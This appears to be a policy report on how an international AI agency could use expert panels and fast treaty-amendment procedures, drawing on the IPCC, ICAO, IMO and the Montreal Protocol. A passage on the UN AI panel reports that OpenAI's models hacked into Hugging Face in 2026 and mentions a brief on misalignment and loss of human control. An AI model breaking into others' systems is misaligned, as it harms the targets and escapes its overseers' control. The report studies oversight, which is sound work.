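The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more influence. Its 195 member states help choose the questions and comment on drafts. Member states and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists makes the selection. More than 700 people wrote the main reports of the sixth assessment, without pay from the IPCC. An assessment cycle takes six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

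Government delegates approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary for policymakers line by line, working through it with the authors until no government objects. The authors can reject wording that contradicts the full report, but a government can keep an accurate sentence out. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the full report, which governments accept without rewriting. The benefit of line-by-line approval is that a government can't easily dispute a sentence in climate talks after approving it.

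The IPCC's advice has also changed numbers in binding rules. States report their emissions in units of carbon dioxide, so they need a conversion factor for every other gas. In 2013 they agreed to replace the older factors with those from the IPCC's 2007 assessment, which raised methane's factor from 21 to 25 for reports due from 2015. An eight-year delay is tolerable for methane because the gas doesn't change, but rules about AI models would have to be updated sooner.

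### The UN's AI panel

The UN chose a lighter procedure for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General holds an open call and proposes a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest before and during their term. The panel covers only civilian AI and publishes one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs. These publications must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel could not draft an agency's rules under its present mandate.

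Guterres picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had close ties to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

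The nationalities in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* give this count by UN regional group:

| Regional group | Members |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye) | 15 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 |
| Africa | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |

Africa's share of the panel's members is far larger than its share of published AI research. A panel that reviews other people's work can achieve such a balance more easily than a staff that has to run the tests.

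The Council on Foreign Relations found that four of the 40 panel members work mainly for large American technology companies. They include Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended an expert committee with no direct ties to industry or government. The Assembly instead required only disclosure and the limit of two members per employer.

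The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and gathered in person in Madrid in April. It released its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members were appointed.

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives a better measure of the panel's speed. It examines how OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, in activity that ran from May to July 2026. The panel published the brief on 21 September, 16 to 20 weeks after the activity began and 7 to 12 weeks after it ended, depending on the exact dates. At METR's current rate, 16 to 20 weeks is slightly more than one doubling.

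This was very quick for a UN body. The panel doesn't need governments or the UN to approve its findings, and it released the brief unedited. It also relied on existing evidence from the two companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR, because it has no right to demand logs or question engineers.

The panel reviewed how fields such as aviation and nuclear power handle similar risks, but it made no recommendations. Its work will feed into the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which also cannot make binding rules. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) gives the Dialogue's date as May 2027, about a year after the incident began.

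The panel's speed may also have reduced scrutiny of its work. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of security and corporate oversight mainly as a fault in the model. They also criticise passages that attribute motives to software, such as one about agents that "willingly" accepted a loss for the group. The panel did acknowledge that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. But outside reviewers could have raised such objections before publication.

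### The EU's scientific panel

Unlike the UN's panel, the EU AI Act's scientific panel has a formal way to make a regulator look at a particular model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission appoints up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public. At least four fifths must come from the EU or three associated countries, with no more than three from any one member state or associated country.

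The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the law's conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs the support of a majority of the members, currently 31 of 60. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its investigative powers. With the support of a third of the members, an expert working on a task can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but the office may refuse.

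Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts from August 2025, a year before it gained its full powers of investigation. But it was still accepting applications for the panel then. It appointed the members on 1 June 2026, almost a year after opening the call (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026), so nobody could send an alert for the first ten months.

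There is no public sign that the panel has sent an alert since. It held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, covers this work but mentions no alert. The panel may have seen no need for one, since the office was already investigating the incidents that most worried the panel. The Commission might also keep an alert confidential if it contained trade secrets.

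The payment rules may discourage alerts too. The Commission pays experts for tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The panel also gets its secretariat from the AI Office and the Commission's research centre. An international agency should pay for both requested tasks and self-initiated alerts, because an unrequested warning may be a commission's most useful work.

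The membership list also shows how few experts are available. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, including Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, and Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's own lead scientific adviser. If the same experts advise several bodies, agreement between those bodies is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Independence and political acceptance

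Governments disagreed about the UN panel's independence while negotiating its mandate. Tony Oweke, who represented the developing countries' bloc in UN talks on AI and wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. The bloc's position reflects a reasonable fear that governments will ignore advice they had no part in. Rich countries could point to the IPCC, where approving a summary has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

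Governments could not agree, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel's working methods open. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements, and to publish them. After the preliminary report, Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* complained that the panel had still not explained how it secured its independence from industry or states. According to Oweke, governments had also been unwilling to put the UN's digital technology office in charge of the secretariat, yet that office now coordinates it.

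The American vote suggests that independence alone does not win over a government that objects to the whole project. Giving governments control of the text may not either, since the United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the IPCC. A commission's procedures matter more to undecided governments.

| Design feature | What it mainly protects | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Governments cannot edit findings | Independence | Governments can disown them |
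| No jobs or contracts with AI companies | Independence | Excludes people who know current practice |
| Public procedures and recorded minority views | Both | More work before publication |
| States nominate and the governing body appoints | Acceptance | A state can drop a member it dislikes |
| Limits on members per country | Acceptance | Some of the best candidates miss out |
| Governments choose the questions | Acceptance | Awkward questions may go unasked |

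The Montreal panel is the best starting point for an AI agency's expert commission. Governments would nominate and appoint about 20 members and could ask them questions but not change their answers. The commission should also be able to choose its own questions and send alerts, as the EU's panel can. Lab engineers could attend as observers, as industry representatives do at ICAO. Members would need to see the secretariat's confidential evidence; otherwise they would depend on company disclosures, as the UN panel did.

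The treaty could require the governing body to accept or reject each recommendation in writing within, say, 60 days, and to give reasons for any rejection. Governments would still make the final decision, but they could not leave the experts' advice unanswered.

The agency should pay the members itself, so that governments and employers don't control who can afford to serve. This would cost relatively little. At the take-home rate of a P-5 official in Vienna, 60 days' work a year would cost about $48,000 per person, or roughly $1 million for 20 people.

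## Amending technical rules by tacit acceptance

After a governing body accepts its experts' advice, the new rule still has to become binding on the member states. Aviation and shipping treaties do this by tacit acceptance, in which the governing body adopts an amendment that takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. Under explicit acceptance, an amendment takes effect only after enough states declare that they accept it. The difference matters because most governments do nothing about most technical amendments, and under explicit acceptance their inaction can keep an amendment from taking effect.

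### ICAO's procedure

The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that founded ICAO, sets out the procedure in four articles. Article 37 commits states to making their aviation rules as uniform as they can and requires ICAO to write international standards. Article 54(l) makes ICAO's Council responsible for adopting those standards as annexes to the treaty. Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote for adoption, or 24 of the Council's 36 members. The amendment then takes effect after three months, or a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of member states disapproves. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it immediately notifies ICAO of the difference. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022) explains how these provisions work together.

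ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and a proposed new one typically takes about two years to be adopted. *Adoption of Amendment 44 to Annex 15* (ICAO, 2025) lists the dates of one small amendment, which show how the time is spent. The amendment removed a requirement to issue a certain kind of notice to pilots about space weather (solar activity that can disrupt radio and satellite navigation).

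ICAO's meteorology panel proposed the change. The Air Navigation Commission first reviewed it on 24 November 2022, and in January 2023 ICAO sent it to states for comment. The commission considered the replies in June 2024, and the Council adopted the amendment on 2 April 2025. States had until 4 August to disapprove. No majority did, so the amendment became effective that day, which made it part of the annex. It became applicable on 27 November, when states had to start following it or declare a difference.

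ICAO took three years, from first review to application, to remove some paperwork, and only about eight months of that followed adoption. The amendment was part of a larger set of changes to space weather services and did not address an urgent danger, so ICAO had little reason to hurry.

ICAO's policies also deliberately slow the amendment process. *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*, a United States paper for ICAO's 2022 assembly, reproduces them with some proposed changes. States should get at least three months to comment on a draft and another three to disapprove the adopted text, and ICAO should not amend any annex more than once in a calendar year. The Council may skip the consultation if it considers a matter urgent.

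The last step before adoption, by contrast, can be rushed. Council members may receive the final text only ten working days before they meet, according to the Council of the EU, which must settle a common EU position before each session.

States sometimes get much longer to apply a rule. Thirteen amendments to seven annexes took effect in 2025, according to ICAO's *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025). Most of their provisions applied by the end of November, but those on obstacles around airports will not apply until November 2030. An AI rule that required new chips or more secure data centres would need a similar delay, though one that only introduced a new test method would not.

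### What silence shows

According to ICAO, no amendment has ever drawn disapproval from a majority of states. This is weak evidence of support, because a majority is very hard to assemble. Of ICAO's 193 members, 97 would have to object within a few months. Only 74 states answered the consultation on the space weather amendment, so it would still have taken effect if all 74 had later disapproved.

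Some governments stay silent because they agree with the amendment, and others may not have read it. ICAO's assembly noted in 2016 that few states reply to its letters (ICAO, 2018). A government that dislikes a standard may also stay silent because filing a difference is easier than persuading 96 others to object.

By 2024, 188 states had filed differences through ICAO's electronic system, so nearly every member departs from some standard. Some of these departures are harmless, because a state must also declare a difference when its own rule is stricter than ICAO's or achieves the same thing by other means. Even when a state falls short of a standard, declaring the difference tells foreign airlines what to expect.

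Undeclared differences are more worrying. A state that ignores a standard may file nothing, so nobody can tell from the 188 states' notices how many standards governments ignore. In its letter on the space weather amendment, ICAO reminded states that its assembly and Council had repeatedly found their notices "not entirely satisfactory", because many were late or out of date. The American paper adds that many states have trouble keeping up with frequent amendments. It also partly blames ICAO for setting deadlines that the world's airlines and regulators could never have met, such as those for equipment that tracks aircraft in distress and for cockpit recorders that store 25 hours of sound.

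Tacit acceptance thus puts amendments into force reliably, but it does not guarantee compliance, because states still have to change their own regulations. When the European Commission reviewed a batch of ICAO amendments in 2022, it found that EU law already matched some, such as a requirement for systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, but that others required new EU rules. An AI treaty could shorten this step by requiring each member to pass a law that applies the annex "as amended". Every later change would then bind companies automatically, although such a law would raise constitutional objections in some countries.

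### Why the IMO gave up explicit acceptance

Shipping has tried both procedures. Governments amended SOLAS, the treaty on safety at sea, six times between 1966 and 1973. Each amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none received it, according to IMO's *Conventions*. The number of acceptances required also rose as more states joined, so amending a treaty could take more acceptances than bringing it into force had. In 1974 governments wrote a new SOLAS that contained all six amendments and introduced tacit acceptance. IMO amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

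The IMO still uses explicit acceptance for changes to its founding convention. Amendments adopted in November 1993 took effect in November 2002, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* lists another set, from December 2021, as not yet in force. Both sets enlarge the IMO's Council, which is a political matter, so they are weaker evidence about technical rules than the SOLAS amendments are.

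MARPOL, the 1973 treaty against pollution from ships, has one of the IMO's tacit procedures. Its Article 16, which South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986) reproduces in full, sets these steps for an annex:

1. The IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before the responsible committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts it by two-thirds of the treaty parties present and voting.
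3. The committee sets a period of at least ten months for objections. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half the world's tonnage.
4. Otherwise it enters into force six months later, except for parties that have rejected it or declared that they must first approve it expressly.

An amendment takes at least 16 months from adoption to entry into force, though news reports often mention only the ten months allowed for objections. An uncontested change to the appendix of MARPOL's Annex V, which covers ships' garbage, is about the best case. According to the IEA Database Project's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*, the IMO received no objections, so the change counted as accepted on 1 February 2005 and entered into force on 1 August. The committee must have adopted it by 1 April 2004 to leave ten months for objections.

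| | ICAO's space weather amendment | Legal minimum for a MARPOL annex |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 28 months from first expert review | 6 months from circulation |
| Adoption to acceptance | 4 months | 10 months |
| Acceptance to application | 4 months | 6 months |
| Total | 36 months | 22 months |
| Doublings at METR's current rate | 10 | 6 |

Both are too slow for AI test methods, even without counting the drafting. ICAO spent most of its time before adoption, and the Chicago Convention would have let it finish the rest in three months. The IMO's longest waits come after adoption, and its committee can't shorten them because the treaty sets minimum periods. The founders of an AI agency should therefore keep any minimum periods in its treaty short or let the governing body set them.

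Treaty drafters should also be careful with MARPOL's tonnage rule, which gives extra weight to countries with large ship registries. An AI treaty could copy the rule by weighting countries by their computing power, but the United States, which has most of the frontier labs, might then be able to block every amendment alone. If the treaty counted only states, a third of the members could block an amendment even if none of them hosted a lab, and the countries that do host labs could be outvoted.

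### The Net-Zero Framework

Since April 2025 the IMO has been trying to pass a far more ambitious amendment to MARPOL, this time to Annex VI, on air pollution. The Marine Environment Protection Committee approved a draft of the amendment, called the Net-Zero Framework, that month. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025) described the framework as the first in the world to combine mandatory emissions limits with a price on greenhouse gases across a whole industry.

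The framework would set two levels of targets for cutting the emissions intensity of ships' fuel between 2028 and 2035. A ship that missed them would have to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on how far it fell short. The money would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping. The framework was legally an amendment to an annex, like the change to the garbage rules, but in practice it came close to a worldwide tax.

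The committee met in October 2025 to adopt the framework. The United States had threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). During the meeting, the United States also asked the committee to switch to explicit acceptance. Article 16 already lets the committee choose explicit acceptance when it adopts an amendment to an annex, although Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* describes the request as a change to the rules.

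Under tacit acceptance, opponents would have had to collect enough objections before a deadline to block the framework. The switch to explicit acceptance would instead have required supporters to collect written acceptances from two-thirds of the parties, with at least half the world's tonnage between them, so a government could have blocked the framework by not acting.

The United States and Saudi Arabia argued for explicit acceptance, a slower procedure, because states were so divided on the question. Most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance. Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance sometimes does not work, and the World Shipping Council, an industry group, warned of uncertainty lasting years or decades. China had supported the framework the day before but now seemed to favour explicit acceptance. The chair found a majority for the existing procedure and referred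 the question to a drafting committee.

The committee never decided on the IMO Net-Zero Framework. DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* reports that states voted 57 to 49 on the last day to adjourn for a year. Saudi Arabia had proposed the adjournment, which passed with 54% of the votes. Adopting the framework would have required two-thirds, or 71 votes if the same 106 states had voted. The opponents stopped the framework before any period for objections could begin.

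The amendment's opponents could have let it pass and opted out, but MARPOL treats a state that declines an amendment as a non-party for the purposes of that amendment. According to the copy in the IEA Database Project, the treaty also requires parties to treat non-parties' ships no more favourably than their own. A ship from a country that had opted out could therefore have faced the new rules in other countries' ports. This makes MARPOL hard to evade, but it also gives opponents a strong reason to defeat an amendment.

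IMO (2025) said states would use the year to work towards consensus. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) reports that nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework when the committee met in spring 2026, and that Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez told them they were back on track but had to rebuild trust. The committee planned to consider adoption again on Friday 4 December.

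That session never took place. *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reports that a working group had already ended without an agreed text, and that several delegations had argued that Annex VI could not cover mandatory payments. The committee instead used the Friday for its ordinary meeting and postponed the decision for a second time. Dominguez said that forcing a vote could make later work on guidelines and verification harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

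States did agree on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the text would start with a single set of targets and split them into two levels at an unspecified later date. Companies could also invest in emissions projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned. In *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), the World Resources Institute blames a handful of countries for the delay and says most backed the original design.

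In October 2025, the committee was also due to adopt tighter limits on sulphur, soot and nitrogen oxides from ships in the North-East Atlantic, under the same annex and procedure as the carbon price. The adjournment delayed those limits too, but the committee adopted them in spring 2026, according to DNV's *IMO MEPC 84*. Tacit acceptance was therefore still available for an ordinary pollution rule while the dispute over the carbon price continued. An AI agency should vote on routine updates separately, so that a dispute over one measure can't delay the rest.

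The American request was plainly a tactic, but it had a reasonable argument behind it. A government that lets its silence count as consent to pollution limits has not obviously agreed to a worldwide charge. Supporters could answer that requiring explicit acceptance would probably have killed the framework. Both points suggest that an AI treaty should specify in advance which changes can pass tacitly. Under MARPOL, the committee makes that choice when it adopts an amendment, and by then everyone knows which procedure will help their side. In an AI treaty, changes to test methods and reporting forms could pass tacitly, while any fee or new prohibition would need ratification.

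### Which AI rules would fit

Tacit acceptance has worked best when governments had already agreed on the purpose of a rule and were only adjusting the means. An improved test for biological risks would meet that condition if the treaty already required states to have models tested. Whether a lower compute threshold would meet it depends on what happens above the threshold. If companies only have to report their training runs, lowering it adds some paperwork. But if the runs are banned, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, lowering it could stop one worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and governments would probably fight over the change as they did over the carbon price.

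Who bears the costs matters as well as how large they are. Nearly every country has airports and airlines, so most ICAO standards cost each government a little. AI rules would fall on a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, which would give two powerful governments strong reasons to resist an amendment. In the shipping dispute, the United States showed that it is willing to threaten countries that vote the other way.

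Companies that operate across borders tend to want common rules, which helps. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wanted a global measure to replace separate regional charges and was disappointed by the December 2026 delay, but the shipowners' support did not save the framework. AI labs sell their models worldwide and may also prefer one set of tests to a different set in every country. But they need a common rule less than shipowners do, because a ship has to enter foreign ports, while a lab can train a model and use it in research without leaving its home country.

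Opt-outs are the least suitable feature for AI. If a country declares that its airport fire service falls below ICAO's standard, the danger is mostly to flights that use the airport, and airlines can plan for it. But if a country with a frontier lab opts out of a testing rule, a dangerous model from that lab could harm people anywhere. Countries can also opt out of measures with large economic effects. For example, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision* (2025) deals with differences between EU law and ICAO's carbon-offsetting scheme for airlines.

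An AI treaty could borrow MARPOL's remedy and have members keep untested models out of their markets, wherever the developer was based. That would put pressure on a lab that wanted foreign customers, but it would not affect models the lab used only internally or weights that anyone could download. The treaty should therefore allow opt-outs for matters such as report formats, but not for the tests.

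Countries may find it easier to keep up with an AI agency's amendments than with ICAO's, even if the agency has to revise its test methods several times a year. ICAO's members struggle although each annex should change at most once a year. But a country without a frontier lab or a large data centre would have little to change at home, so most of the work would fall on a few regulators, who could say early on whether a deadline was realistic.

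The procedure would also have to be much faster than the existing ones. Suppose the experts took two months to prepare an amendment, states had one month to comment and two to object, and the rule applied a month after that. The process would take six months if the governing body voted without delay. This is about as fast as tacit acceptance could be while still giving governments time to read the amendments, and small governments would find even this difficult.

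At METR's current rate, time horizons would still roughly triple in those six months, so the rules would have to be general enough to remain usable. One ICAO amendment that the European Commission reviewed in 2022 replaced references to particular cockpit display systems with a description of the required performance, so that the standard would still make sense when the equipment changed. An AI annex could likewise require evaluators to use the best publicly available tools for drawing out a model's abilities, without naming a tool that might be obsolete before the period for objections ended.

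## Amending controls by binding majority vote

Tacit acceptance usually lets a government opt out of an amendment. The Montreal Protocol removes that choice for changes it calls adjustments. Its parties can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already lists, and the new limits normally bind every party, including those that voted against them, six months after the UN sends out the decision. No party has to ratify the change. But governments need a full amendment to add a chemical to the lists.

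### Article 2(9), clause by clause

The power comes from Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which has four clauses.

Clause (a) limits what the parties may adjust. They may change how much of a listed substance countries can produce or consume, and by when. They may also change the factors that convert tonnes of a substance into a common measure of damage. In 1995, for example, they lowered the factor for the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6, so 1,000 tonnes counted as 600 instead of 700. The parties must base adjustments on assessments by the treaty's expert panels.

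Clause (b) requires the secretariat to send every proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

Under clause (c), the parties must first make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt an adjustment with two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. About 50 of the 198 parties are not in the developing-country group, so about 25 of them could block a change that everyone else wanted.

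Under the original 1987 voting rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the listed substances, which favoured the rich countries that used most of them. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) contains the change to the present double majority. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints the old and new wording side by side.

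Clause (d) makes the decision binding on all parties. Unless the decision sets another date, it takes effect six months after notification by the UN, which keeps the treaty's official records. A state that cannot accept an adjustment has to leave the whole treaty, which requires a year's notice.

Parties cannot opt out of an adjustment, but they could opt out of the treaty's list of products containing CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known ozone-depleting gases). Governments adopted this list, Annex D, under a separate procedure that allows objections. According to the United Nations' *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*, Singapore accepted only part of the list in May 1992, leaving out household refrigerators and other products. The full list took effect for every other party, and Singapore accepted the rest eleven months later.

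Governments appear to have adopted every adjustment by consensus, without ever forcing a vote. The voting rule may still have helped, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle for concessions. But no large country has had to decide whether to obey an adjustment it voted against, so the treaty's success does not show that outvoted states would comply.

### Seven rounds of adjustments

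UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from seven meetings. The dates below come from UN notices and from national treaty records, such as Verdragenbank's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* for the first round. (Verdragenbank is the Dutch government's treaty database.)

| Adopted | In force | Months | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
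| 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8 | CFCs and halons (firefighting gases) to end by 2000, instead of a 50% cut and a freeze |
| 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 10 | Halons to end by 1994 and CFCs by 1996; earlier dates for two solvents |
| 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 8 | Methyl bromide to end by 2010 in rich countries, instead of a freeze |
| 17 September 1997 | 5 June 1998 | 9 | Methyl bromide to end by 2005 in rich countries and 2015 in developing ones |
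| 3 December 1999 | 28 July 2000 | 8 | End dates for extra production to supply developing countries |
| 21 September 2007 | 14 May 2008 | 8 | Faster phase-out of HCFCs |
| 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 | 7 | None tightened; new exemptions for HCFCs |

The 1995 methyl bromide changes took effect on 1 January 1997, slightly later than the other changes agreed that year, because the parties had set that date.

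The last round of adjustments loosened the rules by allowing small amounts of HCFCs for servicing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns (Canada Treaty Series, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2023). A fast procedure can therefore also weaken a rule quickly, which would matter to an AI agency under pressure from labs.

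The time from adoption to entry into force varied mainly with how long the UN took to send the notice. The UN took six weeks in 2018 and almost four months after the 1992 meeting. Including the six months' notice before each meeting, the whole process took 13 to 16 months. AI time horizons would double about four times in that period at METR's current rate.

### The 2007 decision on HCFCs

HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons) harm the ozone layer less than CFCs do and replaced them in many refrigerators and air conditioners. Governments brought HCFCs under the treaty in 1992. The United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) gave developing countries until 2016 to freeze their HCFC consumption and until 2040 to end it.

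That schedule soon looked too generous. The treaty's 2006 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer over the middle latitudes would recover around 2049, about five years later than in the previous assessment. One reason was that countries were likely to produce more HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, than scientists had assumed.

Governments that wanted faster cuts under the Montreal Protocol had to get their proposals to the other parties by mid-March 2007, six months before the annual meeting. According to Verdragenbank's *Adjustments to Annex C of the Montreal Protocol*, the meeting adopted a new schedule on 21 September, the UN sent notice of it on 14 November, and it became binding on 14 May 2008. This was 14 months after the deadline for proposals.

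Developing countries now had to freeze consumption in 2013 at the average of their 2009 and 2010 levels. They had to cut it by 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020 and 67.5% in 2025, and end it in 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment until 2040. Rich countries' limit for 2010 fell from 35% of the baseline to 25%. At the same meeting, the parties promised developing countries stable and sufficient funding for the phase-out. UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* records that developing countries met both the 2013 freeze and the 2015 cut.

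The rule became binding quickly, but companies had more time to adapt. The first new limit for rich countries applied about 19 months after the adjustment entered into force, and the first for developing countries more than four years after.

### Kigali and the limits of the power

HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons) replaced many CFCs and HCFCs. They do not damage the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases, so governments wanted to limit them too. Because the treaty did not list HFCs, the parties could not limit them by adjustment, no matter how many agreed.

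The parties to the Montreal Protocol needed an amendment, which took seven years to negotiate, according to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2016). Governments adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. It entered into force more than 26 months later, on 1 January 2019, but only for states that had ratified it. Ratifications passed 100 in 2020, and the parties were still adopting decisions on the subject at their 37th meeting.

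Most of the difference between Kigali and the HCFC adjustment came before adoption. Some of that difference reflects the subject, since Kigali extended an ozone treaty to climate policy. The four earlier amendments are a fairer comparison because each was adopted at the same meeting as a round of adjustments. The adjustments took 8 to 10 months to enter into force, while the amendments took 19 to 27 months. The 197 parties at the time did not all ratify the four amendments until 2014, fifteen years after the newest was adopted.

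The November 1992 meeting in Copenhagen used both procedures. The Global Atmosphere Division's *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) lists faster cuts in CFCs and halons as adjustments, because those substances were already controlled, and the first limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide as amendments. Once methyl bromide was controlled, governments could tighten its limit by adjustment, and they did in 1995 and 1997.

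The Kigali Amendment extended the same procedure to HFCs. *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (Canada Treaty Series, 2019) limits rich countries' consumption to 15% of the baseline from 2036 and lets the parties adjust that schedule under Article 2(9). States therefore need to ratify once for each new group of chemicals. A state that has not ratified the amendment is not bound by its HFC limits or by later adjustments to them.

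The 1987 text was less clear about what a two-thirds vote could change. One sentence seemed to let such a vote add a substance, although the same article referred to the slower amendment procedure. The London Amendment deleted that sentence.

### Why governments gave up the right to refuse

Governments knew in advance roughly what a majority could do to them. It could set a lower limit or an earlier date for a named chemical, but it could not regulate a new industry. Before they agreed to a deadline, they also knew from the expert panels whether substitutes existed. If there were none, the parties could exempt essential uses.

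The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The treaty also let these countries apply many of the early controls ten years later than rich countries. If the money does not arrive, a developing country can notify the secretariat that it cannot comply, and the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until their next meeting has considered the problem.

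Countries had reason to join the treaty because parties had to stop trading the listed substances with non-parties. A country without its own chemical industry could therefore lose its supply by refusing to join. The ban also covers states that have joined but have not accepted the controls on a particular substance, though only for that substance. A fairly small number of companies made most CFCs, so governments had few producers to watch, and several of those companies stood to gain because they could sell the replacements.

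AI also has few producers, since few companies can train frontier models or make the chips for them. The other conditions hold less well for AI. A fund would do little to persuade the United States or China, which would bear most of the costs and can afford them. Whether substitutes exist depends on the rule. Labs can usually run a better test if required to, but a lab barred from training a larger model has no equivalent product to sell. Governments are therefore more likely to accept binding votes on tests than on bans.

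Even a binding international vote may need domestic action before national courts will enforce it. A US appeals court refused to treat a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, on exemptions for methyl bromide, as enforceable federal law.

### What an AI agency could adjust

An AI treaty could allow adjustments to numbers and dates already in its annexes, but require amendments for new subjects and new kinds of duty.

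| Proposed change | Procedure | Nearest case under the Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months instead of every six | Adjustment | Earlier phase-out dates |
| Change how operations on a new chip count towards a compute threshold | Adjustment | Methyl bromide's conversion factor |
| Lower a reporting threshold within a range set by the treaty | Adjustment | Lower limits on CFCs |
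| Extend rules for general-purpose models to specialised models that design proteins | Amendment | HFCs |
| Require permission for training runs that companies only had to report | Amendment | None |

A change to a number can still be very large. In 1990 an adjustment turned a 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out. If an AI treaty copied Article 2(9) without limits, a majority could lower a reporting threshold from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24. At the prices used earlier for the agency's own computing, the smallest training run covered would then cost about $2 million instead of about $210 million, which many more companies and some universities could afford. The treaty should state how far a vote can move each number, so that parliaments know the largest change they are agreeing to.

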